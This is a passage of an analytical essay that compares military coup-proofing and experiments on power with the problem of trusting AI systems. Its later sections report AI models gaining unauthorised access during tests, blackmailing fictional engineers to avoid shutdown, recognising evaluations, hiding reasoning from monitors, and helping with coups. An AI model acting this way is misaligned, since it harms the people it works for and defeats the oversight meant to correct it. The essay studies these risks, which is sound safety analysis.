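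Their model attributes a general's rebellion to changed circumstances. It cannot represent concealed intent because it assumes that every general would like to rule, and it treats loyalty as a choice rather than a character trait. Under these assumptions, a clean record shows only that incentives have favored loyalty so far. The model could help explain why a country has a coup in one decade and not another, but it doesn't easily explain why Prats and Pinochet, who commanded the same army in the same crisis, behaved so differently.

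In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Jack Paine questions the assumption that an army shares its ruler's enemies. He points out that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their generals have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising and can decline to fight. A competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the ruling elite.

We can add Paine's option of standing aside to the earlier numbers, though this simplifies his argument. With an even chance of winning, fighting for the ruler was worth 0.125. If the rebels would leave the general slightly more than half as well off as he is now, he does better by standing aside. Against an enemy three times as strong, fighting is worth only 0.0625, and he would stand aside for slightly more than a quarter of his present privileges, so a stronger enemy makes him less loyal. If the rebels would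 shoot him, standing aside is worth nothing and McMahon and Slantchev's result holds again.

The disagreement is therefore about what the general expects from the ruler's enemies. Chile's generals could expect the army to survive Allende's fall, and Egypt's could expect it to survive Morsi's when crowds demanded that he go. Paine also attributes disloyalty to changed circumstances, but this explanation applies to more officers than the coup models do, because a general who won't lead a coup may still let one happen.

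### Rulers who prefer less able aides

*Dictators and their Viziers*, a 2011 model by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, starts from the idea that an aide who judges danger well can also judge when to change sides. As McMahon and Slantchev describe it, an able aide is more likely to know how strong the enemy is, which gives him a greater incentive to betray the ruler. The ruler therefore hires someone less able, who is more loyal on average and costs less to keep. He still avoids completely incompetent aides, because they would waste resources on harmless enemies.

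The threshold formula shows how ability alone could determine whether an aide rebels. Suppose half of all plots against a ruler have a 90 percent chance of success and half have a 10 percent chance. An aide with a threshold of 0.84 who can't tell them apart sees a 50 percent chance every time and never joins. If he judges plots correctly 90 percent of the time, a plot that looks strong to him has an 82 percent chance, and he still stays loyal. At 95 percent accuracy the chance is 86 percent, and he joins. The ruler could keep him loyal by raising the value of his post, u, from 60 to 80, which lifts the threshold to 0.92, above the chance of even the strongest plot. A less able aide would stay loyal without the increase.

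The aide's aims never change, so this is mainly a model of changed circumstances. He stays loyal until he gets an offer that is good enough and recognises it as such. If he had always known he would accept such an offer, this would also be a model of concealed intent.

The result depends on treating competence as good judgement about the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev object that an incompetent aide also makes the enemy more likely to win, which weakens the case for appointing one to save money. In their own model, competence means fighting ability, and the ruler pays nothing extra for it but does pay for weapons and troops. He therefore does best to appoint the most capable general he can find from a privileged group and limit the general's resources.

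McMahon and Slantchev used Saddam Hussein's high command to test whether rulers want able generals only in an emergency. If they do, Saddam should have replaced his able generals with loyal but mediocre ones once the war with Iran ended in 1988. Of the 27 men in the high command in 1987 or 1988, 11 still held the same posts by 1990 or 1991 and 8 held higher ones. Two had retired, two had died, and McMahon and Slantchev couldn't trace the other four. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76 percent of those still alive.

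This is reasonable evidence that Saddam didn't turn against able generals as soon as peace came. It is weaker evidence on whether he had traded ability for loyalty when he first chose his commanders. He had drawn heavily on party members and men from around his home town, and many of his early commanders fought badly. McMahon and Slantchev reply that he had believed good Baathists would make good commanders, so he misjudged their competence rather than deliberately sacrificing it.

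*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times column by one of the two economists who wrote the viziers paper, calls the paper's model a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. In a later dynamic model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes for him, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and his subordinates become less able to stop his worst decisions.

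A ruler who wants a mediocre general must also be able to recognise one. Bhutto misjudged Zia, and ability can be as easy to hide as disloyalty. Bils and colleagues model a spy whose target knows she is an adversary but doesn't know whether she has secret intelligence. She avoids using it so that she seems ignorant, and the target grows careless until she is too tempted not to act. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models delegation to AI agents by a user who is uncertain about both their honesty and their ability. This is closer to Bhutto's position than a model with only one hidden trait.

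In the model that Gehlbach is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, an aide can overthrow the ruler and must then decide whether to appoint an aide of his own. A highly competent ruler can risk having an able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü. A weak ruler may do better with no deputy, because he would have to concede too much to keep one from staging a coup. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years without a regular right-hand man and was often his own defence minister.

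## Experiments on how power and high stakes change conduct

In the threshold formula, power can change an officer by raising the value he puts on ruling, but the formula can't show whether this happens to real people, and biographies can't easily show it either. Napoleon's demands grew with his power, but ambitious people also tend to get more power in the first place. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving power to randomly chosen people and comparing them with the rest. The two groups should start out with similar character on average, so a later difference in conduct probably comes from the power, or from something that came with it.

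Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. They note that power usually makes people feel entitled, but that its effects are not always bad.

### Managers and their workers

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to manage workers in a simulated company. Half of them could raise or cut the workers' pay or transfer them, and the other half could only persuade. MacLellan (2013) reports in *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”* that the managers with these powers relied on persuasion in 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker, or 16 percent. The others relied on it every time because they had no other means.

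Kipnis also found that managers with power rated their workers lower than managers without power did. The more often managers with power had tried to influence their workers, the less they valued them. Five of the 14 managers with power (35 percent) wanted to meet a worker for coffee afterwards, compared with 11 of the 14 without power (79 percent). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

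Managers without power were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation, while managers with power tended to credit the pay. Power may have made these managers contemptuous, but some of them may have drawn a reasonable conclusion, because someone who has offered a worker a raise has less evidence that the worker is keen.

MacLellan found no direct replication of the study in the forty years after it, and the specialists he wrote to knew of none. He then ran a pilot with seven participants acting as managers and reported that they hardly used their powers. But he counted only threats of punishment, and all four managers who could offer a raise did so. Three of the seven also correctly suspected that their workers didn't exist.

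The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards soon mistreated students playing prisoners, is much better known but no more reliable. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* points out that a small group of young men can't represent the full range of human personality.

### Leaders who could take more

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students real control over other people's money. In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of 478 participants from a Swiss business school as leaders. Each leader decided once how much to pay himself and his followers, who sat in the same room but didn't know who their leader was and had no say. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. He could be more generous than that or take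 50 extra points, which reduced his followers' total by 60. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some could also take 150 extra points, which reduced their followers' total by 180.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated this design at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table gives the share of leaders in each study who took extra money at their followers' expense. The first study's figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the second's are simple counts.

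| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, no additional option | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, no additional option | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, additional option | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, additional option | 78% | 47% |

In both studies, leaders with the additional option were more likely to take money. Having more followers made a difference only in the first study, and Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge a possible reason other than power. When a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost 20, whereas a single follower would have lost 60, so the leader may have felt he was doing less harm.

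The additional option tripled what a leader could gain, so its effect doesn't show that power changed anyone's aims. A leader who would cheat a follower for 150 points but not for 50 has the same values in both conditions, like an officer who serves loyally until the odds of a successful rebellion improve. On this evidence, changed circumstances explain the leaders' conduct at least as well as the idea that power changed their aims.

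The result is also somewhat fragile. Giurge and colleagues excluded fourteen leaders whose sessions were too small to keep them anonymous. When these leaders were included, the effect of the additional option was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that leaders who could work out who their followers were may have held back.

Their study does contain one sign that power changed how people think. After learning their role but before dividing the money, the leaders answered questions about unrelated moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain a fatal overdose. Leaders with three followers gave general principles about half a standard deviation less weight than leaders with one follower did. But they took no more money, so it is unclear how much this change in reasoning affects conduct.

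### Good conduct before and after a gain in power

Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment is closer to a ruler's situation, because the same people acted first with little power and then with more. Each of the 168 leaders made fifteen decisions, in three stages of five. All began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 leaders got two more followers, and in the third they also got the lucrative additional option. The other 96 continued as before.

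Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent chose the option that took money from the follower, and the researchers told everyone the result. Among leaders who had rejected that option, 47 percent of those with little power never took money in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those who had gained power. Gaining power made a large difference, but more than half of the leaders who gained none also broke their own standard. Participants' answers about responsible leadership were poor evidence of how they would act, even with one follower and very little at stake.

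The leaders' early conduct was not much better evidence. In the researchers' model, an estimated 40 percent of the leaders who later gained power took nothing from their follower in the first stage, and only 22 percent took nothing in the third. On these estimates, at least 18 of every 40 leaders who took nothing in the first stage, or 45 percent, took money in the third. Among leaders whose power stayed the same, the share who took nothing went only from 50 to 49 percent. Among those who gained power, most of the decline came when they got the additional option. The smaller change after they gained two followers could have been chance.

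The researchers had also measured the students' honesty several weeks earlier, using a personality questionnaire. Honest leaders took less at first, but the researchers found no sign that power affected them less than it affected others. They concluded that honesty did not protect leaders from the effects of power, though an experiment with 168 leaders could easily miss a modest protective effect. If honest leaders take less at first and worsen by the same amount as dishonest leaders, they should still behave better with equal power. A ruler would then be right to prefer honest people for promotion, but should expect them to behave worse than they had before.

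Power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone, which suggests that power affects some people more than others, even if honesty doesn't explain the difference.

Bendahan and colleagues propose a test to distinguish a change in the leader from a change in the temptations he faces. The leader would get new followers and new options, but his choices about his first follower would stay exactly the same. If he then treated that follower worse, better opportunities could not explain the change.

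### Whether power brings out character

DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, tested whether power lets people act on the character they already have. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, they measured moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. Among people with a weak moral identity, those who felt more powerful acted more selfishly, while among people with a strong one, those who felt more powerful acted less selfishly.

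If this is right, power would make good officers better and bad ones worse, so a ruler has less to fear from promoting a good one. MacLellan describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which people who thought of relationships as exchanges used power to give absent partners more of the work, while people who felt responsible for others took on more of it themselves.

Bendahan and colleagues didn't find this pattern for honesty. The two studies measured different traits, so both could be right, but the researchers also meant different things by power. DeCelles and colleagues' survey could show only that feeling powerful and acting selfishly were correlated in some people, and unselfish people who feel powerful may be unusual in other ways. In their laboratory experiment, people wrote about a time when they had power, which made them feel powerful without giving them any actual power.

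### The record of studies that prompt a feeling of power

In priming, psychologists ask people to recall, imagine or act out having power, on the assumption that they will then behave for a while as powerful people do. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, cite a review of 399 experiments on power up to 2015, in which 54 percent of the methods for varying power used priming. A weakness of priming is that someone who has just written about being in charge can often guess what the researcher expects and play along.

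Khademi and colleagues tested whether power changes risk-taking in 1,632 people online. They primed some participants and gave others real power to divide lottery tickets among five people, without being able to keep any. More of the primed participants guessed the study's purpose. Power slightly raised the risk people said they would take, but had no significant effect in either of two tests where their choices affected their pay. The study did not measure honesty, but it did test the effect of power on people who had nothing to steal.

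Attempts to repeat priming studies have mostly failed. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, by Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, examined 70 close replications of 49 findings about social priming in general. The effect was smaller than the original in 94 percent of the replications, and only 17 percent found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Replications were most successful when one of the original researchers took part.

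Specific claims about power have replicated no better. An influential 2006 study reported that power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate it, a 2016 study that found no such effect. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction* lists a failed 2023 replication of a study on how power affects people with mixed feelings. Khademi and colleagues report that in replications of "power posing" studies, adopting an expansive posture made people say they felt more powerful but changed nothing else.

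Replication Index's blog post *Experimental Social Psychology is Not a True Science* (2026) describes Sotola's analysis of priming studies. About 76 percent of the studies reported a significant result, but Sotola estimated that their average chance of getting one was only about 12 percent. If that estimate is right, researchers probably left many failed studies unpublished or kept analysing their data until they found a significant result. According to the post, this makes the published studies poor evidence that priming works, but doesn't prove that it never does.

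Of the studies of power described here, the laboratory half of DeCelles and colleagues' paper depends most on priming. Kipnis's study partly depends on it, because his students played managers of an imaginary company, a kind of role-play that Khademi and colleagues count as priming. Bendahan and Giurge gave their leaders real money to divide and didn't ask them to think about power. The failure of priming therefore does little to weaken the finding that leaders take more when they can gain more, but it does weaken the evidence that power makes good people better.

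### Lost wallets

Larger temptations don't always make people behave worse. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, public offices and other institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries, and recorded whether the person who took each wallet contacted its owner. According to the University of Michigan, where Cohn works, 40 percent did so when the wallet held no money and 51 percent when it held a small sum. People were more likely to report the wallets with money in 38 of the countries. Neither economists nor members of the public had predicted this.

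In three of the countries, the researchers also tried a larger sum, about $94, and 72 percent of people reported the wallet. Maréchal thinks this is because people don't want to see themselves as thieves, and keeping more money feels more like theft. Shaul Shalvi, an outside researcher, told Scientific American that the same pattern in 38 of 40 countries suggested "a very clear, robust finding".

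Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, points out an obvious limitation of the experiment. Unlike someone who finds a wallet while alone in the street, the person at the desk got it from someone who had apparently decided not to keep it, and may have followed that example.

People returned wallets holding $94 more often than wallets holding $13, so most of them did not behave like the enemy in Sobel's model, who is honest only until the stakes are high. But each person received only one wallet, so the results don't rule out a minority who would return $13 and keep $94, and a ruler choosing a guard commander has to worry about such people.

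When there was more to gain, the leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments took more, while the people with the wallets became more honest. One likely reason is that the leaders were choosing from a list of permitted options, which doesn't feel like stealing. If so, an officer's conscience restrains him only when he sees a coup as a crime. Pinochet, Zia and Tchiani all described their coups as rescuing the country, and an officer who believes this about his own coup can seize power without feeling that he is stealing it.

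### From student leaders to generals

The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment earned about $59 on average and gained an extra $3 each time they chose the most selfish option. They held power for only fifteen decisions. They also knew that researchers would see their choices, which may have made them more careful or made the experiment feel like a game. The people with the wallets didn't know they were in an experiment, but they had no power over anyone and could gain at most $94.

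A more basic difference is that no follower in the money experiments could stop a leader, even one with very little power. The researchers varied how many people a leader controlled and how much he could take, but he always got what he chose and never risked punishment. An officer with limited power can be arrested for trying to take more, though probably not once his power is decisive. None of these experiments tested what happens when a person who could be punished gains enough power to prevent it. Bendahan and colleagues suggest that later studies should add a risk of being caught.

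The leaders were also chosen at random, whereas generals compete for promotion. In a laboratory experiment, Gidseg (2025), *The Allures of Power*, found that many people value control over others for its own sake, and that people differ in how much they will pay for it. People who badly want power may be more common at the top of an army than among business students, although years of discipline may also have made generals more restrained than 21-year-old students.

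The money experiments therefore support the claim that some people who behave well when they have little to gain will behave worse when they can gain more. We can't use the 45 percent of students who lost their clean records to estimate how many loyal generals would seize power, because a general has far more to gain than $3 but could also be shot if he fails.

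## How far the comparison carries over to AI systems

An AI system is in a position more like an officer's than like that of the students in the money experiments, because its developers can retrain it or shut it down if they catch it misbehaving. People who fear a treacherous turn therefore make much the same argument about AI that a suspicious ruler could make about a general:

1. An AI system has behaved well in tests and in ordinary use.
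2. It has never had decisive power.
3. If its aims conflicted with its developers' aims, behaving well would still have been its best policy while it was weak.
4. Its record therefore tells the developers little about what it would do with decisive power.

Holden Karnofsky makes this case in the Cold Takes essay that describes the King Lear problem. He argues that even an AI that merely aims to avoid modification might calculate that it should behave well in every test people can devise. By an aim he means a state of the world that a system plans towards, as a chess program aims for checkmate. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but Karnofsky's argument requires only that a system's calculations reach different results when it is strong, not that it feels ambition or resentment.

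### How good the record is

AI systems behave well most of the time, but not always. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet.

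How rare these incidents were depends on the denominator, as it does with generals. Anthropic found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only four incidents, the same three and one other it had already identified, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is less reassuring than it looks because only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed any sign of internet access. In most of the rest, Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything real.

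An officer secretly planning a coup would hardly behave like this, because burgling a stranger's office during an exercise would risk exposure for no reason. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) finds that recent incidents at several companies left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, and that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they have done. While that remains true, a clean record is some evidence against hostile aims, because a system that had them would probably have given itself away. The same record will be weaker evidence once systems get better at concealment. The finding is also based only on incidents that people discovered, which would not include well-hidden ones.

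In his 2022 essay, Karnofsky also worried that AI systems were too limited to show the conduct researchers most needed to study, such as deception. He compared this to studying human medicine only in mice. The incidents of 2026 have removed much of that difficulty, though the systems involved still lacked decisive power.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims or conduct that differ from what the developers intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on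 Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check much of the underlying evidence.

A president could feel safe in the same way from a disloyal captain at a distant border post. He doesn't need to trust the captain, but his safety lasts only until the captain gets promoted.

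Assessments of Anthropic's models are already less reassuring than they were in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, including Karnofsky (2025), rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low, though not fully negligible. The August 2026 report raised the rating from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI is helping with the research. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those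 models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A ruler can decide when to promote an officer, but AI systems gain power in the posts they already hold whenever a developer replaces a model with a more capable one. The most sensitive of these posts are probably inside the AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when the company uses them internally. An agent that helps to build and test later models is in a position somewhat like a presidential guard's, because it works close to the people who would have to stop it.

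### Tests that a system can recognise

An AI system can save its bad conduct for a real opportunity only if it can tell real opportunities from tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on one test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

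A trustworthy system would also notice an artificial scenario, just as an honest officer notices an inspection, so noticing a test isn't evidence of bad aims. But it makes good conduct in the test less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile system misbehaves in half the tests it takes for real situations and in none of those it suspects are tests. If it suspected nothing, it would have about one chance in a million of passing twenty tests. If it suspects 96 percent of them, it has a 98 percent chance of passing each one and a 67 percent chance of passing all twenty. A trustworthy system that always passes is then only about 1.5 times as likely to have this record, so the developers learn little more from it than a ruler learns from twenty years of good conduct that a patient traitor would also have shown.

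Developers have a large advantage over rulers because they can run thousands of tests without waiting years. On the same assumptions, a hostile system would have about two chances in a billion of passing 1,000 tests. But that figure holds only if each test offers a separate temptation that the system might accept. A hostile system that would act only if it had decisive power would pass all 1,000, because no test gives it that power.

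Evaluators have relied heavily on a model's written reasoning to learn how it interpreted a test, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable source. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the AI Security Institute had expected. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The remaining 4 percent of cases may therefore include some in which the model considered that it was being tested but didn't write this down.

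Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, which nobody could do to a general. Historians could look for Pinochet's hidden aims only after his coup. If the new methods became reliable, developers could look for such aims in an AI system before giving it more power.

### Whether good conduct carries over

Most people who get a chance to betray someone don't take it. Elite officers attempted roughly one coup for every 28 years of dictatorship, and people who received a lost wallet were more likely to report it when it held more money. Anyone who assumed that all these people behaved well only out of calculation would have been wrong about many of them.

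In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls most current large language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection and what an average person would want, he thinks the choice would be close, and he would probably pick the model. He is still very worried about alignment in future systems.

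The human figures are hard to apply to AI. Many of the officers who stayed loyal never had a good chance of seizing power, and fear of execution probably restrained some who did. The threat of punishment would be a weaker deterrent for an AI system with decisive power. There is also no count of AI systems that held such power and did not use it, so nobody can calculate a base rate for them.

The argument from training is better. Someone who finds a wallet may return it because he has a general disposition to be honest, learned in situations that had nothing to do with wallets. If training can give an AI system this kind of disposition, its conduct while it has little power would predict a good deal about how it would act once it has a lot of power.

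*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far alignment training generalizes, mainly in two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these cases on average.

The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The researchers then tried quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples while using a twenty-eighth as much data.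 The resulting model also did better in a broader audit.

Training models on scenarios from the blackmail test made them pass it but did not improve their scores on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such scenarios and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Someone who judged Sonnet 4.5 by its blackmail record would have overestimated it, much as a ruler overestimates an officer who has learned what promotion boards want.

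One smaller result shows that a learned disposition can be narrow. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model partly drops its trained character when a scene doesn't seem to be about Claude. To counter this, they trained models on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and they found that gains from such documents survived later training.

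Lindsey, writing seven months later, is more pessimistic, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its conduct only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Lindsey is describing the usual result. Kutasov and colleagues chose to describe the techniques that had surprised them by working well, though they also report the narrow failures. Together the accounts suggest that training can produce a disposition that generalises, but that developers can't assume it has done so just because a model passes their tests.

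There is other evidence that the effects of good training can generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best corrections also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers can already measure these faults. Karnofsky points out that when deception seems to fall, a system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when people would catch it. Nobody has a benchmark for what a system does with decisive power, so these experiments can't test the most important form of generalisation.

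Anthropic's case that hidden misalignment is unlikely draws on several kinds of evidence, including its experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training processes, and alignment assessments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four lines of evidence would miss a hostile system one time in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all four will miss it one time in 625. If they all fail for the same reason, such as the system recognising tests, all four will miss it one time in five. Prats's recommendation of Pinochet also relied on evidence that could all fail for the same reason.

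The argument from earlier models also has a parallel in Chile, where Schneider and Prats had both upheld the constitution before Pinochet took command. The argument is stronger for AI because successive models from one company probably resemble each other more than successive generals do. But Anthropic says its assessment is limited in part because a model's capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

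### Coups without accomplices

Even a powerful general depends on people who might refuse. Napoleon needed grenadiers to clear the hall at Saint-Cloud, and Tchiani needed the other commanders to hold back. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and colleagues, argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint by letting armies and governments replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to a single leader. The report estimates that if such systems became as efficient as the human brain, one AI company could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. It adds that a coup leader might not have to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

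The coup leaders in these scenarios are mostly human, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company, and the danger is that AI systems obey them. In one example, a head of state has robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody specifies which takes priority. In another, a chief executive directs his company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until systems secretly loyal to him are running military equipment.

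An AI soldier's record of following lawful orders would be a poor guide to its future conduct if it was loyal to a particular person, because that person might never have given it an unlawful order. Testers can simulate such an order in an exercise, which makes this loyalty easier to test for than a treacherous turn, but they would have to guess whom the system served.

Forethought also considers a leader who uses secretly misaligned AI systems to launch a coup. The coup might succeed for a time, until the systems took power from him. Sieyès made a similar mistake with Bonaparte, though Bonaparte still had to bargain with politicians and persuade soldiers.

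Replacing people with AI could also make coups harder. For example, AI soldiers that reliably refused to join a coup would have given Ladário Telles in Brazil, whose divisions were already in revolt, a force to fight with. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend rules against helping with coups, independent audits for secret loyalties, and military systems from more than one supplier, so that no single person can direct enough of them to seize power. Using several suppliers resembles counterbalancing, and it would work less well if they trained their systems in similar ways and the systems shared the same fault.

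### What copies have in common

An officer who plans a coup has to recruit others, any of whom may refuse or report him. Suppose he needs ten colleagues and each independently has an even chance of agreeing. All ten would agree about once in a thousand times. Ten copies of one AI model facing the same situation would probably all decide alike. If the others agreed, no copy would refuse as Schneider did, so the chance that all ten join would be close to one half.

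Copying also helps developers, because they can examine a thousand copies of a model under different conditions, which a president who distrusted his army chief could not do with the man. If one copy reveals bad intentions, it exposes all the others. But copies have different instructions and surroundings, so one copy's good behavior in one setting doesn't guarantee that another will behave well elsewhere.

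Shared dispositions become a more serious problem when one copy of a model monitors another. In its large search for incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. If Claude had a hidden aim, the reviewer might have had it too. Prats took a comparable risk when he relied on Pinochet to report disloyal talk. Claude did flag all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it reviewed the transcripts properly. Finding a new incident would have been stronger evidence, because a reviewer that shared the hidden aim would lose little by reporting what people already knew.

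### Where an AI system's aims come from

Competition for promotion may favour officers who want control, and humans have always fought over status. An AI system doesn't share that ancestry, and its developers don't have to choose the model most inclined to seek control. In this respect, an AI with a good record may be safer than an officer with the same record.

That advantage is smaller if power is useful for almost any aim. Karnofsky's hypothetical AI disempowers people because they might otherwise shut it down or change it, not because it values ruling for its own sake. AI systems may also pick up human patterns from the human writing they learn from. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on expectations about AIs that it formed in early training, and that many of these probably came from science fiction in which AIs behave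 badly.

Developers can shape an AI system's aims from the start, whereas rulers receive their officers as adults. But the system can still end up with aims its developers didn't want. Karnofsky argues that if the people who grade a model's answers are mistaken about a question, they will reward wrong answers and may train the model to deceive them. Developers who correct only the misconduct they notice may also miss a system that behaves well until it has a chance to betray them, just as a strict promotion board may miss a disloyal officer who is patient.

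### The four explanations applied to AI

Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its current models have what it calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment, which is close to concealed intent. It treats this separately from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations.

Context-dependent misalignment is the nearest counterpart to changed circumstances, and there is much better evidence for it. Models from several companies have blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown, which resembles how Musharraf and Tchiani responded to the threat of dismissal. This required no long-term plan. In the threshold formula, the value of staying in the post had fallen.

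The comparison also gives some reason for optimism. Companies retire AI models after a few years at most, so a model that cared about its own survival would face retirement much sooner than a general does. It would have a motive to act while its chances were poor, and people would probably catch it. That would give them an early warning, which armies rarely get. There would be no such warning if a successor could pursue the model's aims equally well, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that accepts its own shutdown.

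The idea that power changes the officer applies less strongly to AI systems. Simply using a model doesn't alter its network, so ten years in office could not gradually give it a taste for command, as they might a president. Further training could change how it behaves, and so could notes it kept from one task to the next. A likelier problem is that training never settled how the system should treat people who can't stop it. Karnofsky describes this as a shift between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets later. He considers it perhaps the most inconvenient such shift possible, because the system's conduct might change just when people could no longer correct it. Observers might then conclude that power had corrupted the system, even though its aims had always allowed for what it did.

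There is hardly any evidence so far that AI systems face pressure from colleagues. Moody describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. This shows that agents can coordinate in ways their developers did not intend, but not that any of them joined reluctantly. Copies of one model would need little persuading, so a group of models from different companies would be a better place to look for the kind of pressure Pinochet faced.
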